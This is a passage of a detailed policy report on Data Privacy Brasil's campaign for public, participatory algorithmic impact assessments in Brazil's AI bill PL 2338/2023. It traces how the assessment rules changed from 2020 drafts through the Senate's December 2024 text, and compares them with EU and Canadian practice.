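# Data Privacy Brasil's campaign for mandatory algorithmic impact assessments in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

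## Impact assessments and the first text of the bill, 2020 to May 2023

Data Privacy Brasil is a Brazilian digital rights organisation. It wants Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, to require those who build or use high-risk AI systems to assess their effects on fundamental rights before use, publish the results and involve the people affected. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the bill lists as likely to cause serious harm to people, such as hiring or access to public benefits. According to the Senado Federal's legislative record, the Senate approved a version of the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. As of December 2026, the latest firm news is from late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur,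 the member who prepares the Chamber's text.

### What an impact assessment is

An impact assessment is a documented study of the harm a project could do to something society wants to protect, used to decide whether the project should go ahead and in what form. *Contribuição da Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa à Consulta Pública* (Bioni, Zanatta and colleagues, 2020) treats impact assessments as a family of tools, several of which Brazilian law already contained. The Constitution provides for environmental impact studies. Two laws of 2019 require federal bodies to analyse the likely effects of a new regulation before they issue it. The data protection law of 2018 (LGPD) provides for a data protection impact report (RIPD, its Portuguese initials).

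*Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) gives the example of an environmental impact assessment for a highway planned beside a riverside forest. The assessment has to come while the route can still change, whereas a check on whether the builder complied with the law can, if necessary, wait until the road is open. It also argues that the procedure matters in itself, so people with a stake in the decision should be able to understand and influence it, and a sound decision made behind closed doors is not enough.

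An algorithmic impact assessment applies this to an AI system, and it differs from the RIPD mainly in scope. The RIPD concerns the processing of personal data, but an AI system can also affect equality, freedom of expression or due process, and some AI systems use no personal data at all. A recruitment tool might store applicants' data securely, on a sound legal basis, and still reject women more often than equally qualified men. A study of how the company handles data could easily miss that. The contrast is less sharp in law than campaigners tend to make it, because the LGPD's definition of the RIPD mentions risks to fundamental rights generally, though only those that arise from data processing. Bioni and colleagues add that harm from AI often falls on whole groups, so an assessment that considers only individuals is too narrow.

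Assessments also differ in how much they constrain whoever writes them. The 2020 submission sorts safeguards by three readings of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. On the weak reading, uncertainty about an AI system justifies neither stopping it nor imposing duties on the company behind it. On the moderate reading, the company must control the risk and gather evidence about it, but still decides for itself whether to proceed. On the strong reading, the company bears the burden of proof and the decision is open to public deliberation. The submission's example of the strong reading is San Francisco's rules on surveillance technology, which require the city to prepare a surveillance impact report, have the city attorney review it, and get it approved by the Board of Supervisors before using such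 a technology.

### The organisation and its early position

Data Privacy Brasil began as two bodies, a school that taught privacy and data protection and a non-profit research association that published studies and lobbied courts, legislators and government. They merged in 2023. In a 2021 technical note, Data Privacy Brasil said the school had trained more than 4,000 professionals and named the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Access Now among the association's funders. The Luminate Foundation, Eko and the Heinrich Böll Stiftung funded the project behind the 2023 report. Bruno Bioni, a data protection lawyer, founded the organisation with Renato Leite Monteiro and directed the association with him in 2020. By 2023 his co-directors were Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli.

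The organisation's position on assessments goes back to April 2020, when the science ministry, consulting on a national AI strategy, asked whether to make prior impact assessments compulsory for AI in certain sectors. Bioni and colleagues answered that the strategy should adopt assessments of effects on human rights, open to wide public scrutiny. They also wanted affected organisations, or outside consultants with expertise in fundamental rights, to take part at least as reviewers. They warned that without this participation, an assessment would entrench the rule by experts that it ought to prevent.

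Their other argument was based on the RIPD. Article 38 of the LGPD requires the report to cover at least the types of data collected, the methods for collecting and securing them, and the company's own analysis of its safeguards. The law does not specify which activities are risky enough to require a report, whether the report must be public, or how the people whose data are at stake can take part. Legislators had left such matters to a data protection authority that did not yet exist in April 2020. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, was more specific. It requires an assessment for high-risk processing and gives examples. It also provides for national authorities to list the activities that do and do not need one, and requires companies to seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. According to the submission, the Brazilian report would never come into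 widespread use without minimum rules of this kind.

The 2021 technical note presents the earlier prediction as a lesson from the LGPD, stating that an impact report with no minimum procedure in the statute creates legal uncertainty and is harder to put into practice. This is plausible, since a company that cannot tell whether it must write a report has little reason to write one. But the note gives no figures or cases, and the data protection authority was new, so there was not much experience to draw on. The same facts would also support having a regulator fill the gaps quickly, but the organisation wanted the minimum in the statute itself. Bioni and colleagues later described this minimum as a floor and not a ceiling, arguing that too much detail would make the tool too rigid to develop along with the technology.

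The note's immediate target was PL 21/2020, a bill that the deputy Eduardo Bismarck had introduced in the Chamber. It consisted largely of principles. Article 2 defined an "artificial intelligence impact report" as documentation in which AI agents describe a system's life cycle and their measures for managing risk in each phase. (In these bills, an AI agent is a person or organisation in the supply chain of an AI system, not autonomous software.) The bill did not require anyone to write such a report. Under Article 9, AI agents were to deploy a system only after adequately evaluating its objectives, benefits and risks, but the article did not specify the form of the evaluation. Article 13 allowed public authorities to request publication of a report if they could justify the need.

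Data Privacy Brasil welcomed the report and proposed to rewrite the articles around it. Under its amendments, nobody could deploy a high-risk system without first preparing one. The report would be a public document covering:

- the system's objectives and techniques;
- the categories of personal data used and the sources of the data;
- the method of risk analysis, with any internal reviews and audits;
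- the participation of interested parties.

Public bodies would have to prepare and publish a report whenever they planned to use AI. One of the note's models was Canada, where federal departments complete an assessment at the design stage and again before use. The note also relied on a 2021 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, which examined more than 40 policies on algorithmic accountability and listed public participation as one of six factors that make such policies effective.

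The amendments addressed only part of the complaint behind them. They specified what the report had to contain and made it compulsory, but they did not set out stages for the assessment or list high-risk uses. Without such a list, a company would still have had to guess whether the requirement applied to it.

### The Commission of Jurists

The Chamber passed a revised PL 21/2020 in September 2021, and academics and civil society groups objected to the haste. In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for that bill and two others. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law scholar Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Bioni was one of its eighteen members. The commission heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written contributions and delivered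 its draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco introduced a bill based on the draft, PL 2338/2023, on 3 May 2023, with a justification that lists the commission's members (AGORA's unofficial English version, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023).

Data Privacy Brasil, through Bioni, therefore helped to shape the text that it later defended. Bioni's contribution is hard to determine because the justification does not attribute any article to a particular member. The assessment articles resemble what the organisation had asked for in 2020 and 2021, and the organisation was not an independent judge when its 2023 report called them a step forward from the earlier bills.

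### The assessment articles of May 2023

The bill set out the duty in two steps. Article 13 required the developer of every AI system to carry out a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment to classify the system's risk, before placing it on the market or putting it into service. If the system was classified as high-risk, Article 22 required a full algorithmic impact assessment. Unlike the organisation's 2021 amendments, the bill listed high-risk purposes. Article 17 named fourteen, including recruitment, access to education, credit scoring, social benefits, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and border control. The competent authority, the body in charge of enforcement, could add to the list.

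Developers classified their own systems and could save themselves work by finding the risk low. Article 13 addressed this weakness by requiring a record of every assessment that rated a system below high risk, and by letting the authority reclassify systems. Reclassification as high risk made the full assessment compulsory, and a fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful preliminary assessment could lead to penalties. But Article 22 required AI agents to share their assessments with the authority only for high-risk systems. A private developer that wrongly classified its system as low-risk would keep the record on file, and the authority would have to discover the error some other way.

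Article 22 placed the duty on AI agents, meaning both developers and deployers (called providers and operators in the 2023 text), but did not divide the work between them. A deployer is anyone who uses the system in their own name or for their own benefit. Article 23 required assessors to have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence". They could be employees, unless the authority made rules requiring outsiders to conduct or audit the assessment.

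Article 24 supplied the procedure that PL 21/2020 had lacked. It set four stages: preparation, "risk cognition" (identifying and understanding the risks), mitigation and monitoring. The assessors had to consider and record at least:

- the known and foreseeable risks, and the system's benefits;
- the likelihood of harm, including the number of people it might reach;
- the severity of harm, including the effort needed to mitigate it;
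- the logic by which the system operates;
- the tests carried out and their results, with special attention to discrimination;
- training and awareness measures about the risks;
- the mitigation measures, and a justification of whatever risk remained;
- the measures for informing the public about that remaining risk.

Citing the precautionary principle, the bill also required assessors to consider incomplete or even speculative evidence when a system might cause irreversible harm. A supplier or operator that discovered an unexpected risk to people's rights after launch had to tell the authorities and the people affected immediately.

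Article 25 made the assessment a continuous process, with periodic updates throughout the system's life at intervals set by the authority. The articles set no deadline for the first assessment. Article 13 expressly required the preliminary assessment before launch, but the same timing for the full assessment could only be inferred from the order of the steps and from the assessment's purpose of preventing harm. The drafters probably intended this timing, but a company could have disputed it.

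A private company could still launch a system after a bad result, but it had to reduce the risks it found and justify those that remained. This was the moderate reading of precaution from the 2020 submission. Public bodies, by contrast, had to stop using a system under Article 21 if they could not substantially eliminate or mitigate the risks that the assessment identified.

Article 26 made the conclusions of the assessment public, subject to industrial and commercial secrecy. The published conclusions had to include at least a description of the system's purpose and context of use, the mitigation measures and the risk remaining after them, and an account of any participation by affected groups. They did not have to include test results or estimates of likelihood and severity, so an outside reader might learn that a company rated its remaining risk as low without seeing why. Article 43 required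 the authority to collect the public documents in an open database of high-risk systems, again subject to secrecy.

### Whether the public had to take part

Two provisions dealt directly with participation in the assessment. Article 24, paragraph 3, provided that the authority "may establish" further criteria for assessments, including the participation of different affected social segments, according to the risk and the organisation's economic size. Article 25, paragraph 2, by contrast, required that an update of the assessment "also include public participation", through a consultation of interested parties, in simplified form if necessary.

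Under the May 2023 text, a private company could complete its first assessment and launch a high-risk system without consulting anyone, unless the authority had made a rule requiring it. The word "also" might suggest that the drafters took participation in the first assessment for granted, but Article 26 counts against that reading, because it called for a description of the participation of affected groups "if any" and referred back to the optional rule in Article 24. Bioni and colleagues read the bill the same way in 2023, noting in their comparison of laws that it provided for participation only when an assessment was updated.

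Public bodies had a separate duty to hold a public consultation and hearings on the planned use of a high-risk system before contracting, developing or using it. They had to provide information on the data, the general logic of the system and the test results. The consultation and hearings came early enough to affect the decision, but Article 21 did not make them part of the impact assessment.

For everyone else, consultation became compulsory only when the impact assessment was updated, and by then the system might already be sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers. The updates had no schedule, because the executive had yet to designate the authority that would decide how often they were due.

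## The case for public and participatory assessments, 2023 to early 2024

Data Privacy Brasil made its fullest case for these assessments in *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, dated 2023 and published in English in May 2024. Bioni and colleagues call it a position paper and wrote it for people following the bill through Congress. It covers risk-based regulation, algorithmic impact assessments and generative AI, and ends with a chapter on Brazil's circumstances. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung, one of the project's three funders, hosts the Portuguese original.

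Bioni and colleagues compared more than twenty texts, using tables to record when each one requires an assessment, whether it must be published and who takes part. Some of the texts were already law, such as the GDPR. Others were bills, including the US Algorithmic Accountability Act and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and several were non-binding guidance from bodies such as UNESCO. Most came from rich countries or international organisations, because the Brazilian media covered those proposals most. They aimed for "interoperability", meaning Brazilian rules similar enough to work alongside foreign ones without copying them uncritically.

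Two tables in the English edition contain errors. One attributes the four stages and Article 24 criteria of PL 2338/2023 to another bill, PL 759/2023. The other lists PL 2338/2023 twice, once as requiring publication and once as not requiring it. The intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text.

The eighth of the report's ten conclusions calls for assessments to be public, inclusive and rights-based, and to cover social as well as individual rights. The Portuguese heading in *Temas Centrais de Regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) omits "rights-based" and emphasizes social rights.

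### A minimum procedure and its justification

The argument starts with the minimum procedure that Data Privacy Brasil had wanted in the statute since 2020. Bioni and colleagues wanted it to cover the method, criteria and stages, and possibly publication and review. They had good support on the stages, since the OECD reported in 2023 that the main risk-management frameworks share four steps: defining the scope, assessing the risks, treating them and monitoring the results. The bill's four stages are close to these. Bioni and colleagues concluded that only the Brazilian proposal combined a method, a time for the analysis, provision for review and a set of criteria.

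They again give the RIPD as their reason for putting all this in the statute, with no better evidence than in the 2021 note. The footnote cites only the organisation's own 2020 submission and another of its papers from that year. By 2023 there was some experience to draw on, but the chapter doesn't compare how often Brazilian companies write these reports, or how good they are, with practice under the more detailed GDPR.

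Even if the analogy holds for procedure, it gives little support to the demand for publication, because the GDPR has a fuller procedure and does not require companies to publish their assessments either.

### Likelihood, severity and benefits

Bioni and colleagues base the content of an assessment on the work of the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who breaks risk analysis into identifying a risk, estimating its likelihood and judging its severity. Likelihood combines the chance of harm with the number of people exposed. Severity depends on the nature of the harm and the effort needed to overcome or reverse it. Assessors usually grade the result on a scale, such as from low to extremely high. A benefits system that often delays payments by a day would score high on likelihood and low on severity, while one that occasionally cuts off a disabled person's income for months would score low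 on likelihood and high on severity.

These grades look more exact than they are. Someone has to judge how bad it is to lose an income for three months, and under the bill a company could have its own employees do so. Bioni and colleagues also cite the US law scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that the risks of AI are to varying degrees unknown, unquantifiable and open to social dispute. This seems to be the chapter's best argument for including outsiders in the assessments. If no formula can determine how severe a harm is, the people who would suffer it can contribute something that a technical assessor may lack.

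Whether assessments should consider benefits is less settled. Bioni and colleagues cite a committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, which held that an assessment should detect possible violations of rights, not balance them against a system's advantages. That balancing comes later, when someone decides whether to use the system. Yet the bill required assessors to consider and record benefits, UNESCO's recommendation also includes them, and conclusion 8 itself refers to the "risks and benefits to be evaluated".

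These positions are compatible if an assessor describes a system's benefits separately and does not subtract them from its risks. But the bill's list of contents did not require that separation. The committee's example also concerned a public authority, which would have to show that any restriction of a right was proportionate and necessary in a democratic society. Under the bill, a private company would write the assessment and then decide for itself whether to launch, and it could cite the benefits to justify the remaining risk. If Data Privacy Brasil accepted the committee's view, it had reason to ask for a clause separating benefits from risks, but the report contains no such proposal.

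### Repetition and publication

Bioni and colleagues describe the assessment as a "living instrument" that starts before launch and continues for as long as the system is in use. In UNESCO's version, for example, a public body's first assessment informs the design or the decision to buy, a later one helps it choose a supplier and write the contract, and regular reviews follow once the system is running. Among the texts they compared, a California bill required an annual assessment, while the Brazilian bill left the interval to the future authority.

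Bioni and colleagues argued for publishing the results because companies should answer to society as well as to a regulator. Affected people could then check the results, and legislators could use them when revising the list of high-risk uses. They also argued that companies could consult the bill's public database to learn how others had handled similar systems.

The foreign texts varied on this point. A bill in Washington State would have required public agencies to submit a report for approval before using a system, with at least 30 days for public comment. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 required companies to send a summary to the regulator but expressly did not require them to disclose the assessment to the public. The report's table generously counts this as publication "in part", and does the same for the California bill, under which assessments went to the state's Civil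 Rights Department.

The Brazilian bill went further than most by making the conclusions public for every high-risk system, including those of private companies. Bioni and colleagues praised this and did not object to letting the tests and estimates stay unpublished.

### Participation and its three tests

Bioni and colleagues give two main reasons for involving affected groups. Outsiders may notice harms that the company has missed, and people tend to trust decisions more when someone like them has taken part. They argue that participants need the preliminary documents early enough to do their own analysis. They also say the company should record who took part and what they suggested, so that others can check whether their participation made any difference.

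To separate real participation from a formality, they borrow three tests from a framework by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Society Inside:

- **Shared purpose:** the consultation serves the people affected or the public interest, and not only the organisation that convenes it.
- **Credible process:** it is open, inclusive, fair and respectful, with few barriers to taking part.
- **Visible impact:** what people contribute can change the decision, the product or the way the organisation governs it.

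The chapter recommends these tests but does not apply them to the bill, which would not have done well on them. The bill set no purpose or minimum period for the consultation on updates, so a company could have met the duty by emailing a short questionnaire to a few customers. It also did not require the published description of any participation to include what the company changed as a result.

Besides the limit to updates, Bioni and colleagues noted that the bill did not define the "different social segments affected" or the "interested parties". Their own definition of who should take part is very wide, though, and includes lay people, experts, civil society groups, academics and anyone whom the system affects now or may affect later, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. This is reasonable as a principle, but a medium-sized lender could not work out from it whom to invite. They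 accept that assessments are not trivial to carry out, which is why the duty usually applies only to high-risk systems, but they do not estimate what a consultation would cost.

### Social rights

Their third complaint was that the bill was "timid" about harms that go beyond the individual. The bill named respect for labour rights and protection of the environment among its general foundations but did not expressly list either among the matters to be assessed, whereas UNESCO's recommendation did. Bioni and colleagues argued that the omission matters most in poorer countries, which supply badly paid workers to label training data and suffer illegal mining for the minerals in computer chips.

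The demand covers two kinds of harm. An employer can reasonably assess whether scheduling software will worsen its workers' conditions, because that harm comes from its own use of the system. But a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool would have little means of investigating the mining and data labelling behind it, which happen much earlier in the supply chain. Adding "work and the environment" to the list would cover the first kind of harm fairly well. The second would need duties on developers and their suppliers, which the chapter does not work out.

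### What became of the foreign models

The report shows convincingly that many institutions recommend public and participatory assessments, but not that such assessments reduce harm, since nearly all its support consists of laws, drafts, guidance and scholarly argument. These texts are also not independent of one another. For example, according to the report, the Chilean bill was inspired by the EU's AI Act.

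Several of the report's models never became law or were later revoked. Canada's AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. The 2022 version of the US Algorithmic Accountability Act had lapsed before the report came out. Its sponsors introduced a new version in September 2023, which also lapsed. President Trump revoked the US executive order of October 2023, which the report had listed for its provision on public consultation.

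The change in Europe matters more, because the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was a close model for compulsory consultation. It gave representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond. EU negotiators agreed on a different text in December 2023, five months before the English edition appeared, but the edition's tables still used the Parliament's draft. Article 27 of the final Act requires a narrower group of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and notify the authorities of the results. The Act omits the six-week consultation and only suggests, in a recital, that deployers could involve affected groups where appropriate.

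| | PL 2338/2023, May 2023 | European Parliament draft, June 2023 | EU AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Consultation on the first assessment | Only if the authority required it | Six weeks for affected groups, with smaller firms exempt | No binding duty |
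| Publication | Conclusions, subject to trade secrets | Summary, for public authorities and the largest platforms | Summary, for public authorities, with exceptions such as policing and migration |

Even the narrower duty does not yet apply. An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

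This weakens the suggestion that Brazil would be joining an international trend, though it doesn't show that consultation is a bad idea, since legislatures drop provisions for many reasons. A strong Brazilian law would now go further than the EU's on participation by affected groups. Data Privacy Brasil could consistently accept that, because it has warned against copying foreign law, but it would then need to rely more on evidence that these assessments work.

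### Canada's assessments in practice

Canada provides some of that evidence, but only for government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to complete an assessment and release the final results before a system goes into production. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the score determines which safeguards apply. Amendments in 2023 also required institutions to publish the findings of peer reviews before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

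Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that the Treasury Board itself had submitted the only assessment so far. Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* that by August 2024 the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police had all assessed systems.

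In at least one case, publishing the assessments has served a purpose that Data Privacy Brasil hoped for. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which reposted Kaye's study, describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how algorithms influence decisions about his clients. Some of those decisions determine whether a person may work or has to live apart from a spouse.

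*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published assessment of an immigration tool that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Human officers make all refusals. The assessment gives the tool a moderate impact level overall, yet rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It mentions bias tests, audit trails and consultations with academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers, but many supporting documents are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and the form gives little detail about which features of an application the tool uses or how the sorting affects the outcome.

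Das and colleagues then compared this document with applicants' discussions in 3,227 posts on five Reddit forums. About 5% of the posts fell into groups specific to temporary visas. People traded guesses about why officers had refused them and how long they would have to wait. One user asked about a friend who was refused for lack of funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth and feared that a second refusal would harm later applications.

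Reddit users are not a representative sample, and much of this frustration may have little to do with the algorithm, because officers decide which applications to refuse. But a tool that sorts applications can affect how long people wait, and the study found that the assessment did not adequately address how waiting harms applicants. The listed consultations reached lawyers and academics, and applicants might have raised the problem sooner.

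The questionnaire format may be part of the problem. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) had already found that a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews gave little explanation of why harm might occur. The assessment began with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. The Brazilian bill asked for a fuller explanation, though companies would have had to publish only part of it.

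A public database can have similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed Canada's first federal AI register, which listed 409 systems in November 2025. About a quarter of the entries did not specify the data used, and few explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output. The register is separate from the impact assessments, so this is only indirect evidence about them. But it suggests that the database in the Brazilian bill would need detailed rules on its contents to much help someone contesting a decision.

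In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested with 38 university students whether filling in an impact assessment changes how people think. Small teams played the staff of a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams were to use it for job interviews and half for general conversation. Each team filled in one of three existing forms, from the Canadian government, a US federal council or Microsoft. Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The sample was small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the teams did not build a product whose harms could be measured.

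The most useful result for the Brazilian debate is that the wording of the forms seemed to influence which harms students noticed. Five students added stereotyping to their main worries after using Microsoft's form, and no one who used the other forms did. Several students who used the US form, the only one that asked about children, began to worry about them. Some students also raised job losses and the economic effects of automation, which nobody had listed beforehand. If company assessors behave similarly, they are more likely to notice a harm that the law names, which supports Data Privacy Brasil's demand that the bill expressly name work and the environment.

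## What the Senate kept, weakened and removed, 2024

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, to examine PL 2338/2023 and the other AI bills before it. The committee heard 83 speakers that autumn, and Gomes published a preliminary text for comment before presenting a full substitute for the bill in June 2024. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) contains the substitute and his reasons for accepting or rejecting each amendment.

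The most visible change was to enforcement, which the 2023 bill gave to a single authority. The June text divided the work within a national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the system and issue general rules. Sectoral authorities, such as the Central Bank or the health regulator Anvisa, would regulate AI in their own industries, and two advisory bodies would support them. ANPD would also directly regulate any activity without its own regulator, probably including recruitment software.

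*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) dates this change to June and July. It probably happened earlier, because one of the amendments Gomes answered in June already proposed new wording for the SIA's objectives. Companies had pressed for a larger role for sectoral regulators, to avoid concentrating power in a new state agency. Data Privacy Brasil did not object, as it had already argued in 2023 that a general law leaves room for sectoral rules.

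### From the June draft to the December votes

The June draft went further on participation than the 2023 bill. Gomes's preliminary text had called for public participation in impact assessments "whenever possible". Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed making it the rule, and Gomes agreed. Article 28 of the June text required companies to involve the affected social groups, especially vulnerable ones, according to the level of risk and the company's size. This requirement, which regulators could waive or simplify, would have closed the 2023 bill's gap on participation in first assessments.

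Gomes rejected another of Vieira's amendments, which would have required private companies, not only public bodies, to stop using a high-risk system if they could not substantially reduce its risks. The amendment would also have let the authority require impact assessments in more cases.

According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes supplemented his report in July, then on 28 November presented a version with weaker obligations for high-risk systems. Another supplement followed on 3 December. The committee approved the text unanimously on 5 December, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December.

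The table compares the assessment rules at three stages. The June column helps date the changes, some of which came before the November concessions.

| | May 2023 | June 2024 | Approved text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for developers | Compulsory for developers and deployers | Optional, except for developers of general-purpose and generative AI |
| Who must do the full assessment | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | The developer or deployer that places a high-risk system on the market |
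| Timing of the first assessment | Before launch, by implication | Before launch, by implication | Expressly before launch |
| Method | Four stages, nine items to record | Four stages, seven items to record | Risks and benefits to fundamental rights, mitigation measures and their effectiveness |
| Assessors | Expertise and functional independence | Expertise | No requirement |
| Public participation | Compulsory only for updates | Compulsory unless regulators waive it | Compulsory only where regulators require it |
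| Publication | Conclusions, with minimum contents | Conclusions, with details left to regulation | Conclusions, with details left to regulation |
| Updates | Periodic | Periodic, and after significant changes | Periodic, and after significant changes |
| Who writes the detailed rules | One authority | ANPD and sectoral authorities | ANPD and sectoral authorities |

### Who must assess, and when

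The December text keeps the full impact assessment compulsory. Article 25 requires the developer or deployer to carry it out "whenever the system or its use is high risk", taking account of each one's role in the supply chain. Articles 25 and 26 both explicitly require the assessment before the system reaches the market, which the 2023 bill had only implied.

The new wording leaves it unclear whether the duty covers all deployers. It applies to a developer or deployer that "introduces or places" a system on the market, which the bill defines as first making it available to users, free or for payment. An employer that buys a hiring tool and uses it on its own applicants does not obviously do that. The wording also refers to a system's "use", which suggests that the Senate meant to include such employers, since a deployer is by definition someone who uses a system. But a company could dispute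 this more easily than under the June text, which simply named developers and deployers.

The list of high-risk purposes also shrank from fourteen to twelve, and credit scoring was the clearest loss. In June Gomes wrote that credit scoring undeniably had serious consequences for people and should stay in the high-risk category. Yet his substitute had already moved it from the list to the criteria for adding new systems, and the December text includes it in neither place. Regulators could still cover credit scoring, for instance by treating credit as an essential private service.

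The December list also omits the allocation of tasks to workers, which the June text included. Software that evaluates employees is still high-risk, but a program that only assigns shifts may not be. The June text also listed large-scale content recommendation designed to maximise engagement, but Zanatta and Rielli report that the committee's final version left rules on recommending and moderating content to separate legislation.

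The regulators kept their power to identify new high-risk uses. Zanatta and Rielli describe pressure to weaken that power, possibly with the federal government's support. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, had proposed removing the equivalent power from the 2023 bill. Gomes replied that new applications appear too quickly for Congress to keep the list up to date.

### The preliminary assessment becomes optional

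The June version of Article 12 required developers and deployers to classify every system's risk before using or selling it, and to keep the record for five years. Under the approved wording, which appears in Portuguese in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), the AI agent "poderá" (may) carry out a preliminary assessment, and the five-year record is no longer required. Doing the assessment counts as good practice and can earn the company priority treatment when an outside body checks its compliance.

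Skipping the preliminary assessment does not exempt a company from the full one. In the June text, the full assessment depended on the result of the preliminary one, but in the December text it depends on whether the system or its use is in fact high-risk. The sectoral authority can also demand a preliminary assessment, and ANPD can reclassify a system and order a full assessment.

But an authority first has to notice the system. Article 14 exempts technology that does not influence the final decision, so a start-up selling software that ranks job applicants might decide that its rankings are merely advisory and therefore exempt. The June text would have required the start-up to write down that reasoning and keep it. The December text does not, so an inspector who arrives two years later may find no record of how the company reached its view.

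Other articles fit awkwardly with this choice. Article 29 still requires a preliminary assessment from developers of general-purpose and generative systems, which may be deliberate, since such systems have many uses. But developers of high-risk systems must share their preliminary assessments with the sectoral authority under Article 25, and public bodies must publish theirs under Article 23. Both provisions rely on a document that Article 12 does not require, and they look like remnants of the compulsory version.

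### A short minimum replaces the four stages

The June text kept the 2023 bill's four assessment stages and most of its list of what an assessment must record, such as the likelihood and severity of harm. It also kept a version of the precautionary rule on irreversible harm.

The December text drops the stages, the precautionary rule and most of the list. Under Article 25, paragraph 1, the method must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the mitigation measures and their effectiveness. Zanatta and Rielli treat the assessment rules as carried over from the 28 November version, so the cut probably came between June and that date.

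Two companies could now satisfy the statute with very different documents. One might estimate how many benefit claimants its system could wrongly reject and how long each would go without income. Another might write that there is a moderate risk of error and that staff will review complaints. Both documents would cover risk and mitigation, and the second would arguably be complete if the company added a sentence on the system's benefits and another on how well the reviews work.

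The shorter list has two strengths. It includes whether mitigation measures work, which the earlier lists covered less directly. It also refers to benefits "to fundamental rights", where the 2023 bill referred to benefits in general, so a company would find it harder to set its own cost savings against the harm to applicants. Article 18 keeps some of the missing material by separately requiring tests of reliability and safety and measures against discriminatory bias, although the company does not have to include the results in its impact assessment.

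The text still allows for a common method. Under Article 25, paragraph 5, ANPD "will establish" general criteria for assessments, whereas the June text only allowed it to add criteria to those in the statute. ANPD could therefore restore all four stages by regulation, but it could also choose not to. Companies would have no detailed method until it acted.

### Participation and publication

Article 25, paragraph 8, of the December text leaves ANPD and the sectoral authorities to decide when public participation "will be necessary", when a simplified form is enough and what criteria apply. Companies therefore need not consult anyone unless the regulators require it, whereas the June text would have required them to consult affected groups even if the regulators had done nothing.

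The Senate's text requires regulators to decide when a first assessment needs participation, which the May 2023 version only allowed them to do, but it removes the guaranteed consultation on updates.

In the June and December texts, the articles on public bodies also omit the consultation and hearings that the 2023 bill required. They keep the duty to stop using a high-risk system if the body cannot eliminate or substantially reduce its risks.

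Article 28 (Article 31 in June) makes the conclusions of the impact assessment public, subject to commercial and industrial secrets and "in accordance with regulations". Gomes had already dropped the 2023 bill's list of minimum contents by June, so a published conclusion might be a few uninformative lines unless ANPD requires more. Article 44 keeps the public database of assessments for high-risk systems.

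The Senate also weakened the duty to warn people about newly discovered risks. The June draft required a company that learned of an unexpected and significant risk after launch to tell the authorities and the people affected immediately. The later version requires it to tell the sectoral authority and the other companies in the supply chain immediately, but the people affected only "when necessary".

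### Biometric identification by public bodies

Article 23, paragraph 1, in the section on public authorities, requires an impact assessment before biometric systems are used for identification. Zanatta and Rielli give airports and public buildings as examples. The assessment must respect people's ability to exercise their rights and protect them against discrimination.

This duty matters because the high-risk list covers biometric systems only when they recognise emotions. Gomes had narrowed the category in June, arguing that the widespread use of biometric identification showed it did not generally have the potential to cause significant harm. Without the separate paragraph, a city could perhaps install face recognition at its office entrance without assessing the effects. But the article begins by referring to high-risk systems, so a public body might argue that the paragraph applies only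 to those.

The bill bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for certain criminal investigations, searches for missing people, arrests of people caught committing more serious crimes, and the recapture of fugitives. Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024, so it saw an impact assessment as at best a partial safeguard.

### Too many rule-makers

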